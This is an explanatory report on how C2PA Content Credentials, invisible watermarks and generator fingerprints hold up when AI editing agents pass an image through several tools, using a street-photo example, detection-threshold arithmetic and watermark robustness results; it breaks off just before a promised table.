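# Does Provenance Information Survive Multi-Step Image Editing by AI Agents?

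## What marks can an image carry, and what does an editing agent do to it?

Provenance is information about where an image came from and what people or software have done to it since. Cameras have long written some of this information into their files, where anyone could alter it. As AI image generators spread, companies added two sturdier forms: a signed record that travels with the file, and an invisible signal in the pixels. Researchers have also learned to recognise a third form, the statistical traces that a generator leaves in its images as a by-product.

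An editing agent is an AI system that plans a series of edits and calls tools to carry them out. This process can damage all three kinds of mark. One request may send a picture through several tools from different companies, and every tool writes out a new image. How much of the evidence survives depends on the kind of mark and on what each tool does to the pixels and the rest of the file.

### Three kinds of evidence

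The signed record is the C2PA manifest, known publicly as Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group of technology and media companies, maintains the format. A manifest lists statements about the image, for instance that a model generated it, or that an editor opened an earlier photograph and cropped it. A cryptographic hash, called a hard binding, ties the manifest to one file. The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes when any of the covered content changes. The manifest usually sits inside the image file, beside the pixel data, but a copy can also sit in an online repository. Anyone can read the manifest and check its signature with free software.

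A missing manifest proves almost nothing, because many images, real and generated, never had one, and others have lost theirs. C2PA warns that platforms that don't support the format may routinely remove or corrupt this data when they distribute images. OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to the images its models generate, but tells users that a screenshot or file conversion can remove them.

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels. One program, the encoder, changes the image very slightly, and a matching program, the decoder, looks for the change. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes the system that Google applies to all the images its models produce. SynthID is a post-hoc watermark, meaning the encoder works on the finished picture. Latent watermarks are added earlier, in the random noise or internal representation from which a diffusion model builds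 the image. Both kinds end up in the pixels, so they can survive a screenshot that discards the manifest.

Reading a watermark requires the matching detector, whose owner decides who may use it. Google first gave its SynthID Detector to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers; Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced the public version. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. The portal returns either "detected" or "not detected". Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports Google's acknowledgement that a picture marked "not detected" may still come from a model whose maker does not use SynthID, or that heavy editing may have weakened the signal. Very rarely, the detector also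 finds a mark in a picture that never carried one.

Pixels also carry generator fingerprints, which *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) defines as traces that a model's architecture and processing leave involuntarily. The paper compares them to sensor pattern noise, which forensic examiners use to match a photograph to a camera. Its small neural network analyzes squares of 64 by 64 pixels and pools the results. The network identified the correct source among 25 generators for 98.9% of test images, and among 27 generators for 95.0% of images in a second collection gathered in the wild.

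This kind of classifier can be trained without help from the generator's maker, using only sample images (here 750 per generator). It is less reliable on generators that were not in its training data. When Livne and colleagues withheld ten of the 27 generators, the classifier's confidence scores usually separated the withheld generators from the known ones, but it tended to attribute images from a fine-tuned variant of a known model to the known model itself. If the classifier finds no match, the image may be a camera photograph, the output of an unfamiliar generator, or a generated image whose traces have been weakened by later processing.

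C2PA uses "fingerprint" in a different sense, to mean a perceptual hash, which is a short code computed from how an image looks. Gowal and colleagues similarly use "fingerprinting" to mean computing a compact description of each image and storing it in a database for similarity search. *Modelship Attribution* (2025) uses the term more broadly, calling watermarks "embedded" fingerprints and unintended traces "natural" ones. A perceptual hash identifies a picture, whereas a generator fingerprint identifies a model, whatever the picture shows. The hash can be computed for a camera photograph as easily as for a generated image, but it is useful only when compared with a database of stored hashes. Two images of different cats from one generator share a generator fingerprint but have different perceptual hashes. If a second generator redraws one of the cats faithfully, the hash stays much the same,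 while the generator fingerprint may change. Perceptual hashes matter to provenance mainly as soft bindings, which are used to find the manifest of an image that has lost it, though watermarks can also serve this purpose.

### How an editing agent works

Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Visual Generation*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a controller uses image generators and editors as tools. In most systems the controller is a language model or a model that handles both language and images. In Visual ChatGPT, an early example, a language model chose and called the operation the user's request required. *An LLM-LVLM Driven Agent for Iterative and Fine-Grained Image Editing* (2025) describes the planning in more detail. Its language model breaks the request into sub-tasks, selects a tool for each, and produces an ordered list of tools with their settings, which an editing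 module then executes.

Newer agents also inspect the edited images. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to shift a person to the left of the frame, widen the shot, remove the people behind and change the light to sunset. A planner puts these steps in order. For each step, a router picks suitable methods, and each method produces at least one candidate from the same source image. A vision-language model then compares the candidates using close-ups, maps of what changed, and measurements of colour and geometry. It either accepts one, which becomes the source for the next step, or sends feedback for another attempt. These checks all concern how the picture looks, so an image that has lost its manifest can pass as easily as one that has kept it.

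Agents have a good reason to mix tools. Professional retouchers examined 600 sets of candidate edits for Xu and colleagues and found that a single general-purpose editor gave no usable result in 42.7% of them. Specialised methods gave usable results in 175 of those 256 cases, most often for geometry and enhancement. An agent that edits well is therefore likely to pass the image between tools, which makes a continuous provenance record harder to keep.

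The number of edits an image goes through also depends on how the agent retries. If the agent refines its last output, each attempt adds another edit to the same pixels. EditAgent instead starts again from the source, so rejected attempts leave nothing in the final picture. An agent's log can therefore contain many more tool calls than the number of edits made to the delivered image. The retouchers preferred restarting in 102 comparisons and refining in 28, with 14 ties, because small errors accumulate when a model keeps editing its own work.

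### Two types of edit

Ordinary processing computes new pixels from old ones by a fixed rule. Cropping keeps part of the image, resizing averages or interpolates pixels, and re-encoding a file as a JPEG rounds off fine detail. In generative editing, a model generates new pixels, guided by the old image and usually by a text prompt. Inpainting fills a chosen region with new content, generative upscaling enlarges a picture and adds detail the original lacked, style transfer redraws it in another style, and an instruction edit makes a change described in a sentence.

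The distinction hardly matters for the hard binding, since either type of edit changes the content that the hash covers, but it matters a great deal for marks in the pixels. A fixed rule carries much of the old pixel pattern into the new image, whereas a model that redraws a region is built to produce a plausible picture, which doesn't require preserving an invisible signal. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, found that prompt-based editing can make watermark detection fail even when nobody is targeting the watermark, and that the damage depends heavily on the watermark's design. A generative edit may also leave traces of the new model and, if the company adds them, a new watermark and manifest.

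Some tools can involve both types of edit. EditAgent zooms in by cropping and then applying super-resolution, so a single planned step can contain both. Upscaling is ordinary processing when it uses interpolation but not when it uses a generative model, and a user who asks for "a larger version" may never learn which method the agent chose. Masked editing redraws one region, and the tool determines whether the pixels outside it stay the same.

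As a running example, suppose a photographer takes a street scene with a camera that signs its pictures, then asks an agent to tighten the framing, remove a passer-by, enlarge the picture for print and make it look like a watercolour. The agent crops the photograph with a code library, inpaints it through one company's service, upscales it through another's and restyles it through a third's. The original photograph has a manifest but no AI watermark or generator fingerprint.

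When an editor that supports the format crops a signed photograph, it writes a new manifest that names the original as an ingredient and lists the crop. A plain code library writes no new manifest. It may drop the old one, or copy it into the cropped file, which no longer matches the manifest's hash. Each of the three services may then add a mark, damage an earlier one, or do both. Neither the photographer nor anyone else in the chain is trying to remove marks, so any loss is accidental.

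### Thresholds, false positives and bit accuracy

Whether a watermark counts as detected depends on the threshold chosen. One of the designs that Lee and Cho tested carries a 256-bit message. The detector reads 256 bits from the picture and counts how many match the expected message. In an unmarked picture, each bit has a 50% chance of matching, so about 128 will match. Lee and Cho set the threshold at 147 matches, or 57%. If the bits behave like fair coin tosses, about 1.03% of unmarked pictures will reach that threshold and be false positives. A marked picture with 150 correct bits after an edit counts as detected, while one with 146 does not, even though it has only four fewer correct bits.

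Bit accuracy is the share of message bits that the detector reads correctly. For the picture with 150 correct bits it is 59%, compared with 50% by chance. That is enough to establish that the watermark is there, but far too low to read the message, since 106 bits are wrong. Even at 99% bit accuracy, if errors are independent, all 256 bits would be correct in only about 8% of pictures, unless the message includes spare bits for correcting errors. Gowal and colleagues therefore track both bit accuracy and the share of images whose whole code is read correctly.

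Raising the threshold to 167 matches would wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked picture in a million, but it would miss more damaged watermarks. Researchers often report the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of marked images detected when the threshold wrongly flags 1 in 100 unmarked ones. This is adequate for comparing methods, but a platform that checked a million unmarked photographs at that setting would wrongly flag about ten thousand. Gowal and colleagues want rates far below 1%.

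They also distrust the coin-toss arithmetic, because bits decoded from real images usually do not behave like fair coins. They prefer to set thresholds from a sample of real images, but small samples also introduce error. Lee and Cho set most of their thresholds from 100 unmarked images and then tested them on 500 others. For five of their eight watermarks, the false-positive rate was between 1.7% and 3.4% instead of the intended 1%.

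### What it means for a mark to survive

After an edit, a mark can still be present but unreadable, or it can be readable but not describe the edited picture accurately.

| Mark | Still present | Still readable | Still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | The file holds the record | The signature checks out and the hash matches the file | The recorded history covers the edits made so far |
| Invisible watermark | Some of the signal remains in the pixels | The score clears the threshold; for a message, the whole code comes out right | What the mark conveys about the tool's part fits the present picture |
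| Generator fingerprint | Traces of the model remain in the pixels | A classifier can name the model | The named model drew the picture, or the part in question |

If the code library in the example copies the old manifest into the cropped file, the manifest is present but fails validation. OpenAI's *Content provenance* guide for developers classifies a manifest as trusted, valid, invalid or not present, and lists the watermark result separately. The guide's sample response has a trusted manifest but no detected watermark. The picture with 146 matching bits probably still holds some of the watermark signal but fails the detection test. Lee and Cho observed that a watermark can also weaken from edit to edit while its detection rate stays near 100%.

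Whether a mark describes an image accurately is harder to test, because no detector measures it. OpenAI cautions that a detected signal shows that one of its tools probably processed the image, but not how much of the image the tool generated or edited. Suppose the inpainting service in the example adds a watermark. Right after that step, a reader who takes the watermark to mean "AI made this picture" is wrong about nearly the whole street, which a camera recorded. After the watercolour step, the same reader is closer to the truth, but only because a different company's model altered the picture. If somebody recovers the photographer's original manifest from a repository, it will validate against the original file and describe that file correctly, but it won't record the later removal of the passer-by.

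## What happens to a C2PA manifest as the edits add up?

A C2PA manifest describes one version of an image, so it no longer matches once the image is edited. C2PA therefore designed the format so that a compliant tool signs a new manifest for the version it makes and keeps the earlier ones with it, building up a history in the file. If one tool doesn't do this, later tools can sign only for the image they received and what they did to it.

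### What a manifest contains

In C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, a manifest has three main parts. Assertions are statements about the image, such as the camera model, a list of edits or a thumbnail. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each. The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim, and a certificate stored with it identifies the signer. The claim generator, software in a camera, an editing program or an AI service, assembles these parts and has the claim signed.

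This arrangement exposes tampering. Changing an assertion changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash in the claim. Updating the claim to match would invalidate the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

A signer vouches only for the assertions that the claim lists as "created". The claim may also list "gathered" assertions, which the claim generator received from elsewhere in the workflow, such as a caption that somebody typed. A validator, the software that checks manifests, can establish that both kinds are unaltered since signing, but not that they are true.

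One assertion must be the hard binding, a hash that the claim generator usually computes with SHA-256. In a JPEG, the manifest sits inside the file, ahead of the image data, and a hash cannot cover the place where it will itself be stored. The claim generator therefore reserves space for the manifest, leaves those bytes out of the hash, and fills in the hash and signature afterwards. The hash still covers the compressed pixel data. C2PA recommends that it also cover ordinary metadata where possible, such as the camera settings in a photograph's Exif fields, so a program can break the binding by rewriting a caption without changing any pixels.

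Brightening one pixel and saving the result changes an image's cryptographic hash as completely as having a model redraw the whole picture. Saving a JPEG again at a slightly lower quality has the same effect, even when no viewer could see the difference. C2PA intends a hard binding to match only one file and to exclude even resized or re-encoded copies of it. Soft bindings tolerate such changes but cannot replace the hard binding. A hard-binding mismatch therefore shows that the file has changed since it was signed, but not how much it changed or whether anyone meant to deceive.

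### Dropped manifests and stale ones

As with the cropped street scene, software that doesn't support C2PA may drop the manifest or copy it into a file it no longer matches. It drops the manifest if it processes the pixels and writes a new file containing only the kinds of data it supports. Converting the image to another format can also remove the manifest, because some older formats, such as BMP, have no place to embed one.

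Other programs copy over metadata blocks that they can't interpret. The signature on a copied manifest still verifies because the claim hasn't changed. C2PA assesses the manifest and the image separately. The image is valid only if its manifest passes and the content covered by the binding hasn't changed since signing. A cropped photograph with the camera's old manifest fails the second condition.

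A stale manifest of this kind can cause a false alarm, because the validator reports the same mismatch for a harmless crop and for a forgery. But it preserves evidence that a dropped manifest would lose. A reader can see who signed the original and, if the camera included a thumbnail, can compare the crop with the whole scene. A later editor that supports C2PA can carry the camera's manifest forward, with a record that it did not match the file received. Since version 2.1, a claim generator that names an earlier image as an ingredient must validate it, and the ingredient assertion has fields for the result. A stale manifest is therefore more useful than a missing one for reconstructing an image's history, but ordinary viewers may well trust the image without a manifest more, because it comes with no warning.

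A file's history may be missing because someone removed it deliberately. C2PA's implementation guidance advises against removing a file's manifests unless they are replaced with a link to an external copy, and against replacing them with unrelated manifests. But it accepts that a publisher may have reason to remove all details of the capture and editing and leave only its own publishing information. Where a link is used, the external copy may be offline when the next tool needs it. A claim generator that can't retrieve an ingredient's remote manifest should record the error code manifest.inaccessible, so that readers at least know there was a record to look for.

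### How a compliant editor extends the record

The guidance gives the example of a newspaper's media desk that receives a photograph from a C2PA-enabled camera, crops it and darkens the edges. The editing program writes a new manifest for the result. Its first action, c2pa.opened, points to the original photograph as an ingredient with the relationship parentOf, meaning that the edited image began as that photograph. The manifest then lists the crop and the darkening, and the program computes a new hard binding for the finished file.

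The program should also copy the camera's manifest into the new file's manifest store, the container that holds all of an image's manifests. The newest manifest goes last, and C2PA calls it the active manifest. A validator compares only the active manifest's hard binding with the file, so the camera's manifest can remain valid even though it describes an earlier version of the picture and its hash no longer matches the file.

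The newspaper's ingredient assertion links the two manifests by including a hash of the camera's manifest, so altering the older manifest would invalidate the newer one. Someone who has only the edited file can check that the older manifest was signed with the camera's certificate, but cannot check that manifest against the pixels it describes, because the file does not contain the original photograph. They have to rely on the newspaper's software, which had access to both the manifest and the original pixels when it opened the photograph. Anyone with the original file can repeat the check.

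Each manifest in a long chain also has its own signer and certificate, and a manifest without a trusted time-stamp becomes invalid once its certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. An independent time-stamping service prevents this by confirming that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. C2PA recommends such a time-stamp but does not require it, so the oldest part of a history may become invalid while the newer parts still verify.

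Later signers cannot edit earlier assertions, but they may redact some of them, for instance to hide a photographer's location. The new claim must list the redactions, so readers know that something was removed and who removed it. They get no such record when a tool silently drops the manifest.

#### Created, opened, placed or used as input

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper written for version 2.4 of the specification, reserves the action c2pa.created for completely new content that has no parent, such as a picture generated from a text prompt. Every standard manifest must include either c2pa.created or c2pa.opened. Version 2.5 (October 2026) keeps the basic procedure for a chain of edits, in which each tool appends a manifest that refers to the previous one.

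When an editing program adds a second picture to the first, it records the action c2pa.placed and lists the added picture as a componentOf ingredient. If a retoucher generated a bench in one program and pasted it into the street scene in another, the street scene would be the parent and the bench a component, and each could have its own manifest.

The third relationship, inputTo, covers the inputs a person gives a model, such as a text prompt, a mask, a reference picture, or settings like the random seed. Under C2PA, each input should have its own ingredient assertion, but no accompanying action is required because the inputs are treated as context for the generation, not as parts of the resulting picture. Prompts can contain personal information, so a claim generator should have the writer's consent before embedding one. If a manifest has no prompt, the tool may have left it out to protect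 the writer's privacy.

Style transfer shows why the choice of relationship matters. A service that turns a photograph into a watercolour can reasonably record the photograph as the opened parent. But the guidance also lists a "seed image" under inputTo, so another service might record the watercolour as a new picture with the photograph as one of its inputs. The photograph's manifest should survive either way, since the white paper requires a reference to the input image's manifest whenever it has one. Software that followed only the parentOf links, though, would trace the first watercolour back to the camera and the second only as far as the style-transfer service.

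#### Changes that leave the picture alone

All of these are standard manifests, each with exactly one hard binding. When the picture stays the same and only the record changes, the specification allows an update manifest, which has no hard binding of its own and relies on the one already in the chain. An update manifest must name a single parent, may not add a thumbnail, and may list only four actions: opening, editing metadata, publishing and redacting.

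At the end of a job, an agent's software could use an update manifest to add a time-stamp or redact a location, but not to record a crop or any other edit that changes pixels. Even an invisible watermark changes pixels, so a service that adds both a watermark and a manifest has to put the watermark in before computing the hash.

### Labelling what the AI did

The field digitalSourceType indicates how content came about. It takes its values from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The white paper discusses four:

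| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model created the whole image, without existing media as its main input |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the image |
| compositeSynthetic | The image combines several elements, and a model generated at least one |
| humanEdits | A person made the edits |

The field can be set separately for each action. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), which announced the white paper, presents this as how one file can distinguish a human-made original from a later AI-assisted edit. With a single label for the whole file, the photographer's street scene would have to be labeled either "AI" or "camera" from the inpainting onwards, and both would be misleading.

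For an asset that a generative model has modified, at least one of the actions after c2pa.opened, or an associated ingredient, must have a suitable digitalSourceType value. C2PA's own examples are inconsistent about which value to use. The white paper uses compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia when a model removes a tree from a photograph. Its general example of an AI enhancement uses trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which its own table defines as the value for images made entirely by a model. That choice would be defensible if the field described only what the action produced and not the whole picture, but then the tree example should have the same value. The implementation guidance recommends the composite value for inpainting but prints its web address with an extra letter, as "composited". Two upscaling services that each copied an official example could therefore label the same operation differently,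 and a platform that searches for one exact string would miss the other.

None of the four values fits a crop that an AI agent ordered and an ordinary code library carried out, because no person made the edit and no model generated anything. The rule about AI modification doesn't apply either, so the crop doesn't need a source type. The field describes how the content was made, not who or what decided on the change.

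#### Marking the region

If a model altered only part of a picture, the action can include a region of interest. The white paper's tree example marks a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, starting 320 pixels from the left edge and 85 from the top. A viewer program could outline this area to show which part the AI changed. The region can also be a circle or polygon, and its coordinates can be in pixels or percentages of the picture's size.

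Later edits move these regions. Suppose an upscaler doubles the width and height of the picture without the tree. The altered patch now measures 830 by 780 pixels and starts at (640, 170), but the older manifest still contains the old numbers, which are correct for the version it describes. C2PA recommends percentages for files that may be scaled later, because scaling doesn't change them, although cropping does. If an editor cuts away the left quarter of the frame, a point that was 42% of the way across ends up at about 23%. Software that displays the region on the final picture has to account for every later crop and resize, so it needs those steps in the record too.

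The region is also only as reliable as the tool that reports it. C2PA recommends recording it but lets tools omit it, because some tools don't work within clearly defined areas. If a model redraws the entire frame to change one corner, it has altered the whole image, even if the user selected only that corner.

### The street scene with every tool compliant

In the running example, a photographer asks an agent to crop a signed photograph, remove a passer-by, enlarge the picture and turn it into a watercolour. In the first case, every tool supports C2PA, including the cropping tool, and the style-transfer service treats the picture as an opened parent.

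| Step | New manifest | Ingredients | Manifests in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Created; source type for a camera capture | None | 1 |
| Crop | Opened; cropped | Photograph, as parent | 2 |
| Inpainting | Opened; edited by a generative model, with the passer-by's region | Cropped picture, as parent | 3 |
| Upscaling | Opened; enhanced by a generative model | Inpainted picture, as parent | 4 |
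| Watercolour | Opened; edited by a generative model | Enlarged picture, as parent; prompt, as input | 5 |

A validator that receives the finished watercolour starts with the fifth manifest. It verifies the signature and checks that the file's hash matches the one recorded in the manifest. It then follows the parent link to the upscaler's manifest, checks that manifest's hash against the one in the fifth manifest's ingredient assertion, and continues back to the camera's manifest in the same way. All five manifests can pass even though four of them describe earlier versions of the picture that are no longer there.

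A reader can learn from this chain that a camera recorded the scene, software cropped it, and three generative edits followed, the first in a known part of the frame. If the inpainting service included a description, as in the white paper's tree example, the reader may also learn what the service removed. If the photographer supplied a painting as a style reference, like the watercolour in the white paper, the last service would list it as another input.

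Some uncertainty remains even here. A tool may list only some of its actions, and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification recommends that claim generators declare whether their list is complete. C2PA also recommends listing actions in the order they happened but tells readers not to rely on that order, so the actions' timestamps are a better guide. A camera's certificate may be well protected, but readers still have to trust the inpainting company's statement that a model changed only the passer-by's part of the street.

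Long histories also take up space. The specification permits compressing them, which loses no information. The white paper mentions another remedy, in which a claim generator prunes or summarises a branch of the history and keeps only key information about the use of AI. With this method, the last service, the style-transfer company, could replace the four older manifests with an ingredient that has a source type and a short description. The file would still be valid, but the reader would have only that company's summary of what the camera, the crop tool and the other two companies had signed.

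### The street scene after an unsigned crop

If the agent instead crops the photograph with a plain code library that drops the manifest, and everything else stays the same, the inpainting service receives the street picture without a provenance record.

The service can still properly open the picture, name it as the parent, record the edit and the region, and sign its manifest, but the ingredient assertion lacks a reference to an earlier manifest. A validator records ingredient.unknownProvenance for such an ingredient, and C2PA does not count this result as a failure. The upscaler and the style-transfer service then add their manifests as usual.

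The finished watercolour has three manifests instead of five, but its hash matches and all three signatures verify. The manifests show that generative models edited a picture three times, but nothing in the file indicates that a camera took the original. The chain would be the same if the original had come from an image generator, or if the agent had found it on the web. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that provenance is not always complete, because an edit can change an asset without anyone updating the record. A pass from the validator establishes that the file is unchanged since the last signature and that the manifests it still contains are sound.

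The specification allows the inpainting service to record a digitalSourceType for an ingredient that has no manifest. The white paper describes this option for a claim generator that has information about the source, for example because it called the image generator itself and got back a file without credentials. The inpainting service has no such information. Natural noise in a street scene may suggest a camera, but signing a guess would be worse than leaving the field blank. If the agent had told the service that the picture was a photograph, the service could include that statement, preferably among the gathered assertions, for which it takes no responsibility. The reader would then be relying on the agent's statement instead of the camera's signature.

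The option is more useful when the loss occurs later in the chain. Suppose the crop keeps its manifest but the inpainting service returns a file without one, and the agent's own software can sign. Because this software called the generative model, it can list the returned picture as an ingredient and label its source type as AI-made or AI-edited. The record of AI involvement then survives even though the inpainting company signed nothing. C2PA allows this label only on ingredients without a manifest of their own. An ingredient assertion with both a source type and a reference to a manifest fails validation, which also prevents a tool from placing its own label over someone else's signed account.

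After the unsigned crop, the file no longer contains the camera's manifest, and no later tool can recreate it because none has the camera's private key. The photographer may still have the original with its manifest intact, though, or a repository may hold a copy of the manifest that a soft binding can locate. C2PA's guidance describes a broadcaster that loses a video's manifest in older equipment, finds it again using a watermark, and attaches it as an ingredient of a new one. The new manifest records that the provenance was disconnected and later retrieved.

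The tool never signed a record of the crop, so there is none to recover. Recovering the camera's manifest does not help, because it ends with the uncropped photograph. Someone could compare the two pictures and conclude that a crop took place, or the agent's operator could check a log and sign a statement about it, but either would be a later account by someone other than the tool that made the edit. This may hardly matter for a crop. But if the same library had removed a street sign or shifted the colours, the reader could not tell from the manifests alone whether the change happened before or after the camera's shutter closed.

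How much information is lost depends on where the faulty tool sits in the chain. If the upscaler had dropped the manifests, the records of the camera, the crop and the inpainting would have been lost. Only the watercolour step would have a signature, so the file would disclose one of the three generative edits. If the style-transfer service had dropped them, the photographer would receive a picture with no manifest, even if every other company's tool had handled the manifests correctly.

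### How the losses multiply

A calculation with invented rates, not results from tests of real tools, illustrates how quickly a history can break. Suppose that each of four tools keeps the existing manifests 80% of the time, and that the tools fail independently. The chance that the camera's manifest survives all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. The table shows the same calculation for other invented rates and for a chain of eight tools.

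| Each tool keeps the manifests | After four tools | After eight tools |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |

To give the photographer an 80% chance of a complete history after four steps, each tool would need a rate of almost 95%.

The share of pictures with *some* valid manifest falls much more slowly than the share with the whole chain. If each tool either complies fully, which includes signing pictures that arrive without a record, or returns a file with no manifest, then whether the delivered picture has a manifest depends only on the last tool. So 80% of the pictures have one, but only 41% have the whole chain. The other 39% validate with part of their history missing, and they make up nearly half of all the files that pass. A platform that only counted valid manifests would greatly overestimate how well histories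 survive.

A given version of a code library usually treats every JPEG the same way, so an agent that always crops with a library that drops manifests will lose them every time, and one whose four tools all preserve manifests may never lose any. The 80% therefore makes more sense as the share of tools in circulation that keep the manifest, with the agent picking among them according to the task. Using one tool repeatedly is also less likely to lose the manifest than multiplying the odds for each edit suggests. If an agent sends a picture four times through the same randomly chosen program, the chance of keeping the manifest is 80%, not 41%.

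The number of separate hand-overs in the delivered picture's own ancestry matters more than the number of edits, because one manifest can cover several edits. An editing program that crops, resizes and adjusts the colours before it exports the file can list all three actions in one manifest. The record could then be lost at one point, rather than at three if a separate tool made each edit.

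## What does one edit do to an invisible watermark?

An invisible watermark is stored in the image's pixels, so it can survive when a tool drops the manifest. But every edit changes pixels, and even a change too small to see may weaken the watermark.

One edit can do no measurable damage to an invisible watermark or destroy it completely, depending mainly on the type of edit and which changes the watermark's designers built it to withstand. Resaving a JPEG rarely harms a modern watermark, but one written instruction to an AI editor can leave the watermark detectable in fewer than a quarter of pictures.

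### How a watermark gets in and how a detector reads it

The designers of a post-hoc watermark train two neural networks together, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. In the training that Gowal and colleagues describe for SynthID, a program randomly alters each marked picture, for instance by compressing or rotating it, before the decoder checks it. The program then adjusts both networks so that the decoder gives the right answer more often, while a limit on the visible difference prevents the encoder from stamping a bold pattern on the picture. If the watermark carries a message, the decoder also has to recover each bit.

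Training determines where the pattern goes. It favours places and shapes that survive the alterations included in training, and takes no account of others. Designers also have to balance robustness, visibility and message length, because a stronger pattern survives more alterations but is easier to see, and a longer message leaves less signal for each bit. When human raters judged 1,000 generated pictures for Gowal and colleagues, StegaStamp, a highly robust academic design from 2020, produced visible artefacts more often than any other watermark tested.

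A diffusion model builds a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Many latent watermarks replace that random start with noise that contains a hidden pattern, which influences the whole picture. The detector runs the model's steps in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then tests it for the pattern. Other designs alter the generator itself so that every picture it produces carries a mark that an ordinary decoder can read.

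Google chose post-hoc watermarking for practical reasons. A latent mark is tied to one model, so a company with many models would need many detectors. Running a diffusion model in reverse to detect the mark is also slow, and Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check far more pictures than generators make. Post-hoc watermarking does slightly reduce picture quality, a loss that some latent methods avoid.

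Latent methods suit generated pictures but do badly on photographs. In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried three of them on real photographs by converting each photograph into noise, adding the mark and generating the picture again. The results differed too much from the originals to be useful to a photographer. The photographer in the street-scene example would therefore need a post-hoc method to watermark the picture before handing it to the agent.

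### Cropping, resizing and saving again

A crop removes the part of the watermark outside the new frame and shifts the rest. The shift can hinder detection more than the loss does. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested VINE, a watermark that Lu and colleagues designed to survive AI editing. After a crop that kept 95% of each side, and so about 90% of the picture's area, the detector missed the watermark almost every time. Rotating the picture by two degrees had the same effect.

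The likely reason is that cropping shifts the watermark pattern. VINE's decoder scales every picture to 256 by 256 pixels before reading it. If the crop is centred, scaling it back up moves the pattern near the edges by about six pixels, and a decoder trained on few such shifts reads the signal from the wrong places. Designers can prevent this by including crops and rotations in the training.

Resizing and re-encoding leave the pattern where it was and weaken only its finest parts. For years, designers have trained watermarks to withstand both, with good results. Wu and colleagues tested three watermarks by saving the marked pictures at JPEG quality 50, a fairly heavy compression, or by halving their size and enlarging them again. The detectors still found the marks in at least 98.9% of pictures.

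In the broadest test of ordinary processing, Gowal and colleagues at Google took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 changes in six categories: colour, noise, overlays such as text and logos, quality, spatial changes, and combinations. They applied each change at random strengths and again at its most severe setting. Each watermark had a single threshold for all changes, set for an average of 0.1% false positives under the severe ones. This is stricter than using a separate threshold for each change, and closer to what a platform would have to do.

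They compared SynthID-O with seven versions of other post-hoc watermarks. SynthID-O is a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, and it carries a 136-bit message. The table gives detection rates to the nearest percent for four of the eight. WAM comes from Meta and TrustMark from Adobe. A range means tied scores allowed more than one value.

| Watermark | Quality changes | Spatial changes | Combinations | Combinations at full strength |
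|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| WAM | 100% | 84% | 96% | 56% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100% | 41% | 64–66% | 21–22% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 25–26% | 50% | 27–28% |

Across all 30 changes at random strengths, the detector found SynthID-O in 99.98% of pictures, and WAM came second with 90.62%. The spatial column supports the alignment explanation, since compression and similar changes barely affected StegaStamp and TrustMark-Q, but both often failed when the picture's geometry changed.

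Detecting SynthID-O was easier than reading its message. Under the harshest combinations, the detector found the mark in 98.06% of pictures, but bit accuracy before any error correction fell to 89.46%, or about 14 wrong bits out of 136.

Google chose the 30 changes and trains its watermark on a wide range of alterations, so the ranking may overstate SynthID-O's robustness. The larger limitation is that none of the six categories covers generative editing. Gowal and colleagues write that they tested SynthID against weak forms of regeneration, in which a model encodes and rebuilds a picture, and made sure it was robust, but they give no figures. The 99.98% therefore applies to the agent's crop, and is very little evidence that the watermark survives the inpainting, upscaling and watercolour steps that follow.

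### Why redrawing erases what compression leaves

Lu and colleagues investigated why generative edits damage watermarks that survive compression. Any picture can be broken down into low frequencies, which describe broad areas of light and colour, such as the sky above a street, and high frequencies, which describe fine detail, such as brickwork or hair.

Lu and colleagues added a ring-shaped pattern to the low, middle or high frequencies of a picture. They ran the marked picture and an unmarked copy through the same AI editor, then subtracted one result from the other to see how much of the ring had survived. Averaged over 1,000 pictures, low-frequency rings survived largely intact, while those in the middle and high bands mostly disappeared. The researchers suggest that this is because text-to-image models learn mainly to get the overall content and structure right, since that is what a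 text prompt describes, and so smooth over the original's fine detail instead of reproducing it.

Blurring showed this pattern, but JPEG compression did not. A watermark can therefore become very good at surviving JPEG compression and still keep much of its signal where an AI editor will erase it.

The similarity to blurring also made training easier. Training a watermark directly against a large editing model takes a lot of memory, because the program has to trace the effect of each adjustment back through all the editor's steps. Blurring takes far less. When Lu and colleagues added several kinds of blur to the training of a simple watermark, detection rose from 64% to 81% after edits by InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction-following editor, and from 33% to 62% after edits by the newer UltraEdit. The marked pictures looked slightly worse, so the researchers replaced the simple encoder with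 one built from a pretrained image generator, which hid the pattern better. They called the resulting watermark VINE, and trained a second version, VINE-Robust, further with InstructPix2Pix itself.

W-Bench is a set of tests built to compare VINE with eleven earlier watermarks. It contains 10,000 photographs with matching edit instructions and masks. The table gives detection rates for some of the watermarks at a 0.1% false positive rate.

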